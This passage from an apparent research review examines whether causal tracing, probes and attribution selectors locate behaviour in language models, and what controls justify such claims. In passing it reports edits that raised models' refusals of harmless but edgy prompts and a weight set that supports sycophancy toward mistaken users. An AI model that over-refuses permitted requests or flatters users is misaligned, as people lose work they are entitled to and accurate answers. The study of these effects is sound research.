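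ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the variance in that score is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. That leaves little for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test because they varied more for reasons other than the choice of layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%, even though most of the variance was still unexplained.

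The high scores also weaken the original argument. If an edit at layer 21 would have worked almost as well, a successful edit at layer 6 is little evidence that the fact was stored there.

The result held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and for a method that locates facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For those facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

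### Five versions of the editing task

Perhaps inserting a falsehood is the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The examples in the table use the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance across the four methods when the tracing effect was added to a regression that already included the layer.

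| Task | What the edit does | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Raises the probability of "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Raises the probability of the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Lowers the probability of "Spain" | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Raises the probability of "Spain" | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Raises the probability of "Spain" when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

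The relation was clearer only in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance. Fact forcing closely resembles causal tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to recover the right answer. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

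The erasure result is more surprising because deleting a fact seems to require finding it, but an edit can also make "Spain" less likely by writing a new signal that cancels the old one. The score doesn't distinguish these cases.

Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the whole pattern. Each layer adds some information to the residual stream, so a strong edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contributed. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests it matters where information enters the stream.

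Dormant pathways are another possible explanation. Makelov and colleagues also proved that for every patch along one direction of an MLP's activations, there is a rank-one weight edit that makes the same change to the block's output at the patched token. The weight edit acts on all the other tokens too, but in their tests this made almost no difference to the model's predictions.

None of this makes causal tracing wrong. Hase and colleagues conclude that it shows where the model's activations carry a fact, not where to edit the model. Tracing also correctly identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average, although Hase and colleagues didn't test the choice of token fact by fact. Their experiments covered two fairly small models and short English prompts about simple facts.

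Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the link between tracing results and successful edits varies between models. They studied models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, and compared each layer's average tracing effect with the success of edits around that layer. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. The locating method doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream, because tracing, a gradient score and a removal test ranked its layers almost identically. The 0.98 is a correlation between averages, so it doesn't show that tracing one fact in LLaDA reveals where to edit it. Park and Jo chose the layers for their own edits by trying edits at different layers.

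### Inference-time intervention

The second study starts from *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method for making models more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave LLaMA-7B questions with true and false answers, and trained a linear probe on each of its 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

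The intervention, ITI for short, selects the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, it adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output:

o′ = o + ασθ

The direction θ runs from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. The number σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, and α sets the strength. Because the added vector is always the same, an editor can make the change permanent by writing it into the bias of the layer's output projection, a constant that the layer adds to every output.

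TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. In a separate experiment on LLaMA-7B, the choice of heads seemed to matter. The score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% when Li and colleagues intervened on selected heads, but only to 35.4% when they intervened on all heads.

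*REAL* (2025), a later method, selects heads differently from ITI. It reports that simple steering vectors gave markedly different results in Llama2-7B-Chat depending on which method chose the heads. The evidence that truthfulness depends on particular heads therefore looked quite good.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, first obtained a result that seemed to strengthen the case for localization. They repeated ITI on Alpaca-7B with the 16 heads that had the most accurate probes, where Li and colleagues had mainly used 48. As a control, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, calculated ITI vectors in the same way, and tried a range of strengths. The selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random ones often had no visible effect on truthfulness.

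### Finding the best edit at any set of heads

A poor result at a random head could mean that the head is a bad place to intervene, or only that ITI makes a bad edit there. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows. They could not find the exact optimum, so they approximated it by training.

Their training data paired a true and a false answer to each question. They used IPO (identity preference optimisation), a method for training a model to prefer one answer to another. For each pair, let R be the factor by which the true answer has gained on the false one since training began:

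R = [p(true) / p₀(true)] / [p(false) / p₀(false)]

Here p₀ is the probability from the original model and p the probability from the edited one. IPO minimises the sum over all pairs of

(ln R − 1/(2τ))²

(The paper labels this a maximisation, which must be a mistake.) τ controls how far the model moves. With τ = 0.5, the target for ln R is 1, which means the true answer gains on the false one by a factor of about 2.7. With τ = 0.1, the target factor is about 148. Because the target is finite, training is less likely to push the probabilities ever further apart.

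To confine the edit to chosen heads, Wang and Veitch adapted LoRA. Let W be a layer's output projection and o the outputs of all its heads joined together. A rank-one LoRA adds baᵀ to W, which shifts the layer's output by (a · o)b. But b is a vector in the residual stream and doesn't belong to any head. They therefore replaced b with Wc, which splits into one part per head:

shift = (a · o)Wc = (a · o)(W₁c₁ + W₂c₂ + … + W₃₂c₃₂)

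Each cₕ now acts as ITI's vector for head h, and a · o adjusts its strength depending on the text. If cₕ is zero for all heads except the chosen ones, the edit acts only through those heads.

For comparison, they trained the edit on all heads in all 32 layers. The paper calls this fine-tuning the entire model, although it changes only the attention output projections. This edit gave an almost perfect combination of truthful and informative answers, far better than ITI. Li and colleagues' poor result with all heads was therefore due to a limit of their edit, and is not evidence that most heads are irrelevant.

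With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as all 1,024. The random sets often did just as well, even though the same sets had failed with ITI. Without that comparison, the result for the selected heads would have looked like strong evidence that the behaviour is located there.

Editing sixteen heads might give training too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tested 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the full edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The other 19 did less well, so some heads are better to edit than others. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work alone, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430. The paper doesn't report the same single-head test for the heads with the best probes.

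### Why ITI favoured the selected heads

ITI uses the same activations to find which heads have accurate probes and to compute the vector it adds to each head. A head's probe is accurate when its activations on true and false answers are far apart, and the difference between the two averages is then a reliable direction. If the activations overlap completely, the probe is no better than chance and the difference is mostly sampling noise.

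The first control therefore switched from selected to random heads and also replaced a well-estimated vector with a poor one. The change of vector could matter a lot. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, random directions raised LLaMA-7B's score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the usual directions raised it to 42.3%. The selected and random heads also came from different layers, which a layer-matched control would have prevented.

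Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Selecting heads helped much more often when the edit was a difference between averages than when it was learned. A selector can therefore help someone who plans a simple edit by finding places where that edit works, even if it has not found where the behaviour comes from.

The same doubt applies to methods such as Steer2Edit, because one steering vector determines both the components' scores and the content of the edits. Applying the formula unchanged to low-scoring components would be a weak control. Kasliwal and colleagues used a stronger one by training a new edit for the lowest-ranked channels.

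### What the random heads leave open

Wang and Veitch's result is a counterexample, which is enough to show that a successful edit can't by itself establish where a behaviour is located. This would be true even if truthfulness were highly localised in every other model. But the study covered only one model, one behaviour and one way of selecting heads, so it can't show how often successful edits are misleading about location.

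The result also does not show that truthfulness has no location. Training can create a new mechanism in heads that played no part in the old one. A single-head edit has 4,224 adjustable numbers (4,096 in a and 128 in c), and Wang and Veitch trained their edits on 6,560 pairs of answers. That may be enough to teach a model to be warier of questions that invite misconceptions, even if the original model relies mainly on the heads with accurate probes.

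Wang and Veitch go too far when they say that, on the narrowest reading of their results, truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable". They also write that they see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised if editing the proposed place works only as well as editing a random one. That is fair if the purpose is to steer the model, but the trained edits don't test whether the unedited model uses the selected heads to produce the behaviour. Researchers could test that by removing those heads' normal contribution and comparing the damage with that from removing other heads.

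The restriction to chosen heads is also looser than it sounds. As the paper describes it, only c is limited to those heads, while a can respond to every head in the layer. Take a layer with two heads that output one number each, and let W be the identity matrix. Suppose the editor chooses the second head, so c = (0, 1), and training finds a = (3, 0). The new matrix is

```
W′ = | 1  0 |
     | 3  1 |
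```

The edit leaves the second head's column unchanged but alters the first head's, so that the first head now also writes where only the second did before. Similarly, an edit "at" a random head could take its information from a head in that layer that has an accurate probe. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it matters little which heads the edit writes through, but weaker evidence that it doesn't matter which heads supply the information. Limiting a to the same heads, or using a constant strength, would address this weakness.

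With trained edits, the selected heads kept one advantage, slightly better multiple-choice scores, though the gap was smaller than with ITI. These scores compare the probabilities of answers written in advance. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads might affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, because a model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still write something else. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes were trained on TruthfulQA's prepared answers, so the selection may have favoured heads that are good at distinguishing answers of that kind.

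Edits that score equally on TruthfulQA might also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues found that ITI slightly improved LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy on three other sets of questions, for example from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people typed into Google. Wang and Veitch report no such test, so edits at selected heads might carry over to new kinds of question better than edits at random heads.

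### When an edit fails at the right place

A failed edit is also unreliable evidence that a behaviour is located elsewhere. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics in five models. In each model, late layers used a single direction to determine whether to write a plus or a minus. Yet the same intervention at those layers controlled the sign in 4% of cases in one model and 93% in another. The paper attributes the failures partly to redundancy, since several components write the sign and later layers can restore it. The direction also represented "minus" rather than "wrong", so pushing along it doesn't in itself correct a mistake. A researcher who tried the edit only in the least steerable model might have rejected a correct location.

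Confining training to a located part of a model has had similarly uneven results. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained two LoRAs for each of five model families, using the same corrections to AI agents' mistakes. One LoRA covered all layers, and the other covered only the part that the analysis had located. Whether the smaller edit was worthwhile depended on the model. The paper proposed two rules for predicting this, and both failed.

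A weak trial edit may predict the effects of a full edit better than a map of where information is stored. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast which steering directions would change a fact without damaging related ones. The most useful predictor was the model's response to a weaker version of the same intervention, and location scores added little. This helps someone choose where to edit, but it doesn't show where the fact was stored. Checking that requires a model in which the fact's location is already known. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) planted knowledge in chosen parameters to study its removal.

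## Which controls can support a causal claim?

In most models nobody knows in advance where a behaviour is located, so researchers test their claims with *controls*, edits that should fail if the claim is true. A control is informative only if it matches the real edit in everything except the feature the claim is about. For example, if a control that edits a random subset of parameters also differs from the real edit in size, tuning or how badly it damages the model, any of these differences could explain why it did worse.

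### Removing the rows that a selector ranks lowest

Eswar and colleagues tested seven selectors the same way. For each one, they ranked all the rows of a model's attention and MLP matrices together, about 1.4 million rows in Llama-3.1-8B. They set the lowest-ranked share of rows to zero without retraining and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Then they started again from the original model and did the same to the highest-ranked share. If a selector measures importance correctly, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot.

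They also measured how stable each ranking was, using the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 texts and from 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B when they zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. The combined score averages a row's ranks from LRP and integrated gradients.

| Selector | Stability of the ranking | Perplexity after zeroing | Mean accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
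| Unedited model | | 10.6 | 67.1% |
| Combined score | 0.945 | 66 | 39.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 38.3% |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 29.2% |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 29.9% |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 28.5% |
| Random | | 762,286 | 31.6% |
| Magnitude | | 1,050,000 | 30.8% |

A ranking can be stable and still be wrong. Mean activation gives almost the same ranking whichever texts it uses, but zeroing the rows it ranks as safe makes Llama 3 slightly worse than a model that guesses uniformly among the vocabulary's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Magnitude uses no texts, so its ranking never changes, and it did worst of all.

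Wanda's result says little about its usual purpose, which is to compare single weights within a row, not whole rows.

Zeroing 30% of the rows damaged the model whichever selector chose them. Even with the combined score, perplexity rose sixfold and accuracy fell by 28 points. Selection by LRP gave a perplexity about 900 times lower than random selection, but accuracy on the eight tasks was no better. When only 10% of the rows were zeroed, accuracy was still only slightly higher with LRP (32.5%) than with random selection (31.3%), compared with 58.0% for the combined score.

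Eswar and colleagues summarise each selector by subtracting the perplexity after the first edit from the perplexity after the second. This difference means little once a model is broken. With random selection, both sets of rows are random, so the difference should be close to zero, but in Gemma-3-12B it was minus 3 billion. The damage from removing the supposedly safe rows is a better guide.

### The right layers or the right rows?

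A selector can beat random selection just by avoiding the layers where zeroing rows does the most damage. A layer-matched control tests for this. It zeroes as many rows in each layer as the real edit does, but picks those rows at random. The table gives perplexities with 30% of the rows zeroed.

| Selector and model | Rows chosen by the selector | Random rows from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1,301 |
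| Integrated gradients, Qwen3-8B | 229 | 3,239 |
| LRP, Llama-3.1-8B | 830 | 459 |
| LRP, Qwen3-8B | 724 | 649 |

With integrated gradients, the choice of rows within layers reduced perplexity more than tenfold. With LRP, random rows from the same layers did less damage than the rows LRP chose, so LRP's whole advantage over random selection came from its choice of layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the combined score's perplexity of 66 and conclude that the choice of layers can't explain the combined score's success. That is correct, but the comparison doesn't show that LRP's rows did worse than their own control.

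Controls also need to be the same size as the set they are compared with. Eswar and colleagues report that rows on which LRP and integrated gradients disagree carry a stronger signal than the rows picked by the combined score. Their evidence is that zeroing the rows that only LRP placed in the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for the combined score. But the two methods' lists had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5, so they shared about two thirds of their rows, and the rows found only by LRP would make up about 10% of the model. The paper doesn't mention adding others to bring the total back to 30%. Using the combined score to zero 10% of the rows gave a perplexity of only 16.

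### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

The second part of the audit tests whether selectors can find rows for a particular behaviour. Eswar and colleagues used their contrastive scores to find rows that push a chat model toward complying with harmful requests, then zeroed those rows. They calculated the scores from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in each of five categories. They tested on 500 harmful prompts and 500 similar but harmless ones, using a small classifier to label each reply as a refusal or not.

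In Llama-3.1-8B, LRP, integrated gradients and the combined score all raised the refusal rate for hate and crime prompts to 82–95%. The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matching harmless prompts. Because LRP and integrated gradients both succeeded with largely different rows, Eswar and colleagues claim only that the rows are sufficient and specific, not that they are necessary or unique. The better method depended on the model. Integrated gradients won nine of ten comparisons in the two smaller Llama models, and the two methods won five each in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

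The edits made the model much worse on other benchmarks. Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B solved 51% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Its score fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the hate and crime edits, and it solved none of the problems after the LRP edits for medical and legal prompts, which zeroed 10% of the rows. The model also refused more of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which sound dangerous but are harmless. It refused about 30% of them before editing and between 57% and 88% after the attribution-based edits. So although the edited model rarely refused the matching harmless prompts, it often refused more difficult ones.

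The edits' measured effect may also be a product of the scoring method, because the selectors were designed to find rows that affect opening words such as "Unfortunately", and the classifier's scores may depend on the same words. Eswar and colleagues argue that the edits' success on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, makes this explanation unlikely, but the same classifier scored those replies too.

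### Did the controls break the model?

Eswar and colleagues tested whether the choice of rows mattered by comparing each LRP edit with three layer-matched random edits. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused.

| Prompts | Rows zeroed | LRP rows | Mean of three controls | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
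| Sexual | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The paper concludes that LRP finds specific rows within layers, and that LRP's choice of rows causes nearly all of the medical refusals. The differences between the two kinds of edit are very large, but the edits didn't get the same treatment, which could account for part of the differences.

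Eswar and colleagues tuned only the LRP edit. They tried 36 combinations of edit size and penalty strength, and kept the one that produced the most refusals while staying within their limits on over-refusal and perplexity. According to their definitions, they counted those refusals on the test prompts, so they chose the settings on the same data they used to report the result. They made the control edits the same size as the winning edit.

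Tuning explains only a small part of the difference. With 500 prompts, a refusal rate varies by about two points by chance, so picking the best of 36 noisy results might add a few points. The paper lists six of the combinations for hate prompts, and the lowest refusal rate among them was 61.0%, far above the best control's rate.

Damage to the model is a more serious problem. The LRP score penalizes rows that matter in ordinary text, but the controls had no such penalty. In the same audit, zeroing a random 2% of rows in this model reduced its GSM8K score to zero and its score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, to 25%, the level of guessing. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing a random 10% raised perplexity to about 40,000. A model in that state produces gibberish, which the classifier wouldn't count as a refusal.

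The result on hate prompts fits this explanation. The controls refused 27.4% of hate prompts on average, compared with 48.8% for the unedited model, so the control edits reduced refusal. On legal prompts, the controls refused 0.5% on average, down from 2.4% before editing. The LRP edit's 54-point advantage over the controls on hate prompts therefore combines a gain of about 33 points from the LRP edit with a loss of about 21 points from the control edits. Eswar and colleagues scored the layer-matched controls only on refusal and did not report their perplexity or their accuracy on other tasks.

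*Prune to Probe* (2026) deals with this problem by setting a limit on how much the controls may change the outcome. The paper switches off selected neurons to study when a reasoning model can safely stop. If matched random interventions also have a large effect, the method rejects the case, even if the selected neurons have a much larger effect. The layer-matched hate controls would probably fail such a test.

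The audit contains a better comparison for hate prompts. The edits based on integrated gradients and on mean activation each zeroed 0.5% of the rows. Both left perplexity at 13 and lowered MMLU accuracy by about 6 points. GSM8K accuracy fell by 27 points with integrated gradients and 38 with mean activation. Yet the model edited using integrated gradients refused 84.4% of the hate prompts, while the one edited using mean activation refused only 12.4%. The edits did similar damage but had opposite effects on refusal, so general damage can't explain the refusals. However, mean activation isn't a random selector, and it may select rows from different layers than integrated gradients does.

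A random edit of tuned size did surprisingly well on SorryBench. With it, the model refused 84% of the crime requests, compared with 86% for LRP, 76% for integrated gradients and 82% for the combined score. On hate requests, it refused 78%, compared with 80% to 98% for the other edits. It also refused only 46% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, less than with any of the other three edits, although it solved almost no GSM8K problems. The attribution-based edits transfer to SorryBench, but the crime results give no evidence that this depends on which rows are edited.

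A stronger control would pick random rows from the same layers, choosing ones that matter as little in ordinary text as the selected rows. If the model kept working with those random rows edited and still refused only about half of the hate prompts, the extra refusals would have to come from the selected rows' role in refusal.

### How many control edits are enough?

Results for random subsets can be turned into a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well if the real subset were just another random draw. If k of B random subsets do at least as well as the real one, then

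p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The formula comes from ranking the real subset together with the B others. If the real subset is no different from them, it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places, so its chance of landing in the top k + 1 is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

| Control edits (B) | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 99 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 |

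Using k/B instead is a mistake because it gives p = 0 when no control matches the real subset. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this mistake in many genetics papers and programs. In one of their examples, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. Even if no gene has a real effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and correcting for the number of tests cannot remove these false positives.

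With three controls per category, the smallest p-value Eswar and colleagues could get for one category is 0.25, no matter how large the difference. LRP beat all three controls in all five categories. The probability of this happening by chance would be (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.001 if the categories were independent, but they aren't, because edits for similar categories share many rows. This calculation also assumes that the real subset and the controls get the same treatment, so it can't correct for tuning only one of them.

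Ranking one set of heads against 16 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06. A smaller p-value requires further assumptions, for example about how the scores of random sets are distributed. Wang and Veitch report a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ using 16 random sets, so it must depend on such an assumption.

### Removing the right head

Running 1,000 controls can take little compute. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured the effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads once and then drew random sets from the stored results. The task was to continue a repeated list, in which the model reads four unrelated words, then the first three again, and should predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to test them.

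The first problem was in an existing program that Huang audited. To remove an attention head, the program zeroed a block of numbers in the attention layer's output. The output projection has already combined all the heads by that point, so the program removed a mixture of their contributions. The correct method zeroes the head's own numbers before the projection. This is equivalent to zeroing columns of the projection's weight matrix, but the program had effectively zeroed rows.

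This mistake changed which heads appeared to have the largest effects. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the top five heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. A researcher who used the faulty version could have run every statistical control correctly and still drawn conclusions about the wrong heads.

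The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy can miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right. When accuracy is that high, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. The model got none of the addition problems right, so its accuracy on those couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

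On the new examples, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for layer-matched sets. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had an average drop as large as that of the chosen heads, so p ≈ 0.001 for both comparisons.

Testing the heads on new examples rules out that they only looked important by chance. But random heads were easy to beat. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets of examples had a correlation of 0.974, so the heads with the largest effects on the first set were almost certain to beat random heads on the second. The result shows that some heads reliably matter more than others on this task. Beating random heads would be stronger evidence for a selector such as LRP, which predicts the effect of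 removing a component without measuring it.

Huang then tested whether the heads were specific to copying by subtracting their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random heads, with p = 0.078 (77 of the 1,000 random sets did at least as well). Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The chosen heads still had an advantage over random heads on copying itself.

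The larger run doesn't prove that the heads are equally important for both tasks. In DistilGPT2, the heads chosen by the same procedure did appear task-specific (p = 0.001). The comparison also assumes that equal changes in log-probability are equally important on both tasks, which is doubtful when the model can do one almost perfectly and the other not at all. A control task that the model performs moderately well would be better.

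### One effect, several controls

The apparent size of an effect depends on the control it is compared with. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied how irrelevant details affect a model's confidence in physics problems. They wrote sets of four prompts that differ in one detail and have the same correct answer. In one set, the correct answer is a torque of 6.928 newton metres, and the prompts also mention the torque of a separate machine. When the separate machine's torque changed from 3.5 to 6.9, the log-probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer fell by 10.

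They then zeroed the outputs of four attention heads in layer 16 and measured, on 20 sets of prompts, how much of this kind of drop disappeared. A recovery of 1 means the drop was gone. The recovery was 1.870, so on average the irrelevant detail now made the model more confident. One head caused almost all of this change.

| Control | Recovery | Effect of the four heads relative to this control |
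|---|---|---|
| Random change of equal size in layer 16 | 0.021 | 89 times |
| The same knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 | 5.0 times |
| Activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 | 4.6 times |
| Activations from a problem with a distracting detail that didn't affect the model | 0.590 | 3.2 times |

The first control is weak because most random directions in a model's activations have little influence on its output. A paper that reported only this control could describe the effect as almost a hundred times larger than chance. Zeroing four heads in another layer is a stricter test because it removes something the model computes. Activations from another problem are a stricter test still, since the model normally produces such values. When they replace the original activations, more than half of the drop can disappear.

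Even the factor of 3.2 overstates the heads' advantage, because it counts recovery above 1, which is overcorrection. When Mishra and colleagues capped recovery at 1 for each set of prompts, the average for the four heads was 0.969. They don't report capped averages for the controls, but capping can only lower those, so the heads' capped average would be at least 1.6 times that of the strictest control.

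Mishra and colleagues also checked that the knockout didn't damage the model. Accuracy on 40 other sets of problems was 70.0% before the knockout and 71.3% after. This rules out the simplest objection to the refusal audit, that one of the edits had broken the model.

The evidence for these particular heads is weakened because the researchers seem to have chosen them using the same 20 sets of prompts that produced the main result. In tests on ten new sets with other kinds of detail, the knockout worked on all five with an irrelevant quantity, such as the temperature of a wall, but on only one of the five that restated a quantity in different units. It had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B or in a larger DeepSeek model, though the heads there may not have been equivalent.

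### Controls for what the selector found

A random control can match the real edit in more than which layers it changes. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) zeroed a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy. Their random controls used weights from the same matrices with similar magnitudes. Matching magnitudes matters because zeroing a weight of 2 is a much larger change than zeroing a weight of 0.1.

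The edit reduced sycophancy in situations that Shapira and colleagues hadn't used to choose the weights, and it left standard benchmark scores largely intact, so it would have passed the usual checks for specificity. But it also made the model less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, which developers would want it to do. The weights seem to support a general tendency to revise answers in light of new information, which includes agreeing with a mistaken user. Benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics couldn't have revealed this because they don't test whether the model revises its answers. The most useful control behaviours are those that could plausibly share a mechanism with the target.

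Another control repeats the whole selection procedure with shuffled labels. For example, a researcher could randomly relabel prompts as harmful or harmless, recalculate the scores and make the resulting edit. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used this kind of control to test whether models rely on an internal representation of a cue in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the selected direction had a substantial effect. Removing random directions with matching statistical properties didn't reproduce that effect, but removing directions selected with shuffled labels reproduced most of it. The procedure had therefore found a direction that mattered, but there was little evidence that it mattered because it represented the cue.

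A screening test can reject false candidates and still accept features that lack the expected effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders that were especially active before a particular word. The screening test rejected all 16 fake features, but only 45% of the accepted features, when removed from the model, affected predictions of their word more than other predictions. The test was still informative, since only 0.5% of the matched controls had this effect.

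The other 55% may also have had an effect that the removal test was too weak to detect. Researchers can check for this with a *positive control*, which means running the same test on a component known to have the effect. If the test doesn't detect the effect there, its failure to find one elsewhere is little evidence that none exists.

### Which control supports which claim?

| Claim | Comparison needed | Result that counts against the claim |
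|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the behaviour | The unedited model, on prompts that played no part in selection or tuning | The scores are similar |
| The choice of parameters matters | Random subsets of equal size, tuned in the same way | Random subsets often do as well |
| The choice within layers matters | Random subsets with the same number of parameters from each layer, and ideally from each matrix | These subsets do as well |
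| The selector responds to the behaviour | The same selection procedure with shuffled labels | The resulting edit works too |
| General damage doesn't explain the difference | Ordinary tasks, for both the real and the control edits | One kind of edit does much more damage |
| The effect is specific to the behaviour | Related behaviours that have room to get worse | They change by a similar amount |
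| Edits elsewhere can't do the same | The best edit that can be found in other places | One of them succeeds |
| The unedited model uses these parameters | Replacing the component's normal output with its output on other prompts, and doing the same to other components | The behaviour survives, or changes as much when other components are replaced |

Testing the claim that edits elsewhere in the model can't have the same effect requires a new edit for each location. Kasliwal and colleagues trained such edits for the lowest-ranked channels, and Wang and Veitch trained them for random heads.

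Random edits cannot support the claim that the unedited model uses the selected parameters, no matter how many are tested. Editing the selected parameters could work better than every random edit just because a new mechanism is unusually easy to write there.

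## Does knowing the true location improve an edit?

Random controls can't confirm that a selector found where a behaviour is located. Checking that requires knowing the true location in advance, but ordinary training adjusts all the weights together and keeps no record of which text changed which weight.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that treating one selector's choices as the truth is circular, because a second selector's score would measure only its agreement with the first, and both could be wrong. For example, integrated gradients would score badly against the rows that LRP chose for refusal, even though zeroing either method's rows made models refuse.

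Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the location before training. They let certain texts change only selected weights, then test whether edits work better there than elsewhere. They have done this mainly for *unlearning*, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. An unlearning experiment divides the data into a forget set and a retain set. Ideally, the edited model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set, and the edit takes less compute than retraining from scratch.

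### Planting knowledge in chosen weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to control where a model learns something. It resembles the gradient masking in C-ΔΘ, except that the mask depends on the training text. Suppose a model has two weights, and texts about Alice may change only the first while texts about Bob may change only the second. The model still uses both weights when it reads or writes about either person. The mask therefore limits which weights a text can change, but not which weights the model needs to retrieve what it learned from that text.

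Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into a 32-number code and reconstruct the images from it. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of the code and 5–9 to the second half. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

The researchers also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became aligned with that coordinate too, although the researchers hadn't routed them. This effect, which they call *absorption*, is useful to a developer who can label only some of the dangerous text in a training set. It also means a planted location may hold more than the researchers routed to it.

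Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the activations, which still lets the routed texts change some weights outside the chosen region. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, routed biology articles to a reserved set of attention heads and MLP neurons, and then zeroed the reserved weights. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to regain its original performance. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, which disrupts the activations on forget texts, needed only 13 million. Models that had never trained on articles labelled as biology needed 85 million, so zeroing the reserved weights was about as thorough as leaving those articles out.

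This is a good result for developers who can plan ahead, though the method reduces training efficiency by about 6%. But it doesn't isolate the value of knowing a location, because Shilov and colleagues also prepared the location for removal. During training, they switched off the reserved weights while the model trained on some of the other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without those weights. To test the effect of location alone, researchers would have to make the same kind of edit in the right place and in the wrong one.

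### Editing the right tenth of the value vectors

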